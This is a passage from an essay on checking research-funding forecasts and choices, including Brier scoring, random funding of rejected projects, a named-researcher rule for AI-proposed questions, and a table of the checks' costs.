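The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *f*, the score they should expect is

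*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2 should expect to score 0.16 if they report 0.2.

A forecaster who says 0.3 instead should expect a score of 0.17, which is 0.01 worse than for an honest forecast. In the earlier example about a treatment and a puzzle in physics, an exaggeration of exactly this size was enough to change the deliberators' decision. A forecaster with a laboratory to support might gladly accept a slightly worse score to achieve that. Larger exaggerations worsen the expected score much more, with a claim of 0.7 raising it to 0.41, but small ones in the right place can change a decision.

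The score also needs an outcome, and lines of research that nobody funds don't have one. A forecaster who honestly gives uncertain lines a 50 per cent chance should expect to score 0.25 on each, which is worse than on lines that are nearly sure to succeed or fail. If the forecaster instead gave the uncertain lines a 20 per cent chance, the funder might reject them, and they would never be scored. The forecaster's average would improve, but the funder would lose some of its best opportunities.

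### Funding some rejected lines at random

A funder can recover part of the missing evidence by funding a few rejected lines of research chosen at random. The choice has to be random because a committee that picked the most promising rejects would learn only about those. The results from a random draw give a fair estimate for all the rejected lines, and the funder can include those results in the forecaster's score.

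A funder learns very little from a handful of trials. Suppose 20 per cent of the rejected lines would succeed if funded, independently of one another. The chance that five trials all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a funder could easily conclude that the forecaster had been right to reject everything. The funder would need 14 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Even then, a single success would be hard to interpret. If only 5 per cent of the rejected lines would succeed, 14 trials would produce at least one success about half the time. Fourteen failures would be good evidence that the success rate was below 20 per cent, but the funder would need many more trials to estimate the rate precisely.

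The experiment would lose many successes if the budget is fixed. The funder in the earlier example could back 40 lines of research, half of which succeeded. If 20 per cent of the rejected lines would succeed, giving 14 of the 40 places to randomly chosen rejected lines would on average lose about seven successes and gain about three, a net loss of about four. The funder could lose somewhat less by dropping the lowest-rated of the 40, or it could spread the trials over several years.

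Spreading the trials out is a problem when the forecaster is an AI, because companies replace their models every few months. By the time the fourteenth trial finished, the results would be about a model that nobody used any more. The funder could ask the new model to forecast the same lines of research, as long as the results were not in its training data.

Small pilot grants would be cheaper and quicker, but they test only the early steps of a long programme. Also, a draw can include only lines of research that somebody has listed, so a funder who wants to test selection as well as forecasting needs the list of rejected lines to be as wide as possible.

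### A named person who answers for the question

Heidari and Mohseni's proposal, published in October 2026, would let AI systems suggest research questions but make a named researcher responsible for each question pursued. The researcher must endorse the question for reasons they can state, and must have real authority to reject what the system proposed. They would work within priorities set by funders and the communities affected.

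Nobody could enforce a rule that humans must choose the research questions. If a system ranks ten questions and a researcher takes the top one, no observer can tell whether the researcher chose it or simply accepted the ranking. Grant panels and reviewers can, however, ask the researcher to defend the question without the system's help.

Heidari and Mohseni's proposal does not depend on AI being bad at choosing. They assume AI is better than people at the main tasks of science, and they allow that it might predict people's values perfectly. They compare this to predicting an election with certainty, which would not give anyone the authority to cancel the vote. Following Kitcher, they hold that people settle what matters by deliberating about it, so a correct answer that skips the deliberation is not enough. They welcome AI systems that combine people's preferences and propose agendas, provided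 people keep the power to turn them down.

A researcher could pass this test without having heard of project C, or by repeating reasons the system supplied. The rule would be a better check on how options are selected if someone had to answer for the list of options as well as the choice, and be able to explain to a reviewer where they had looked for alternatives.

The paper's own history is a small example. Heidari reports that Claude added about 120 works to her initial list of 18, and that she used its synopses and the abstracts to decide what to read. Claude also identified four of the main objections the paper answers. Another objection, that science has always lost some of its understanding, came from colleagues at a lunch seminar. Although two named people are responsible for the paper, they still benefited from asking others what was missing.

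### What the checks cost

Deliberators could not use every check fully, because the checks all require the same limited money and time. The table lists each check's main drawbacks and the evidence supporting its use.

| Check | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rival informants | Fees, and panel time for each speaker | Mathematical results and a laboratory experiment; many panels already hear opposing witnesses |
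| Adding options and witnesses | Less time for each option | Assemblies have used it, but without comparison panels |
| Publishing rejected options | Record-keeping, and answering complaints | Recommended for the choice of witnesses, but uncommon |
| Separate parties | Extra staff who each need to learn the subject | Proposed for research panels |
| Varied wording and order | A large survey | Experiments on individuals; proposed as a routine check |
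| Brier scores | Years of waiting for results | Well established for forecasts that resolve quickly, but hard to apply to decades of research |
| Random funding | Successes given up elsewhere | Calculations of what a trial would need |
| A named researcher | Time to examine and defend each question | Proposed in October 2026 |

Publishing the rejected projects and granting a right to add options are the best value for a panel that worries about selection. Both are fairly cheap, and each makes the other more useful, since people who can see the rejected projects have a better idea of what to add. A national research council can afford to change the wording, but a town's citizens' jury can't.

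Scoring and random funding make sense only for an institution that will make many similar decisions. A single panel will have disbanded long before the results come in, but a funder that relies on the same forecasters every year could recover the cost by correcting their mistakes. A funder that has replaced its committees with one AI system has the most to gain, because it has given up the disagreement that would have exposed some of those mistakes without scoring or random funding.
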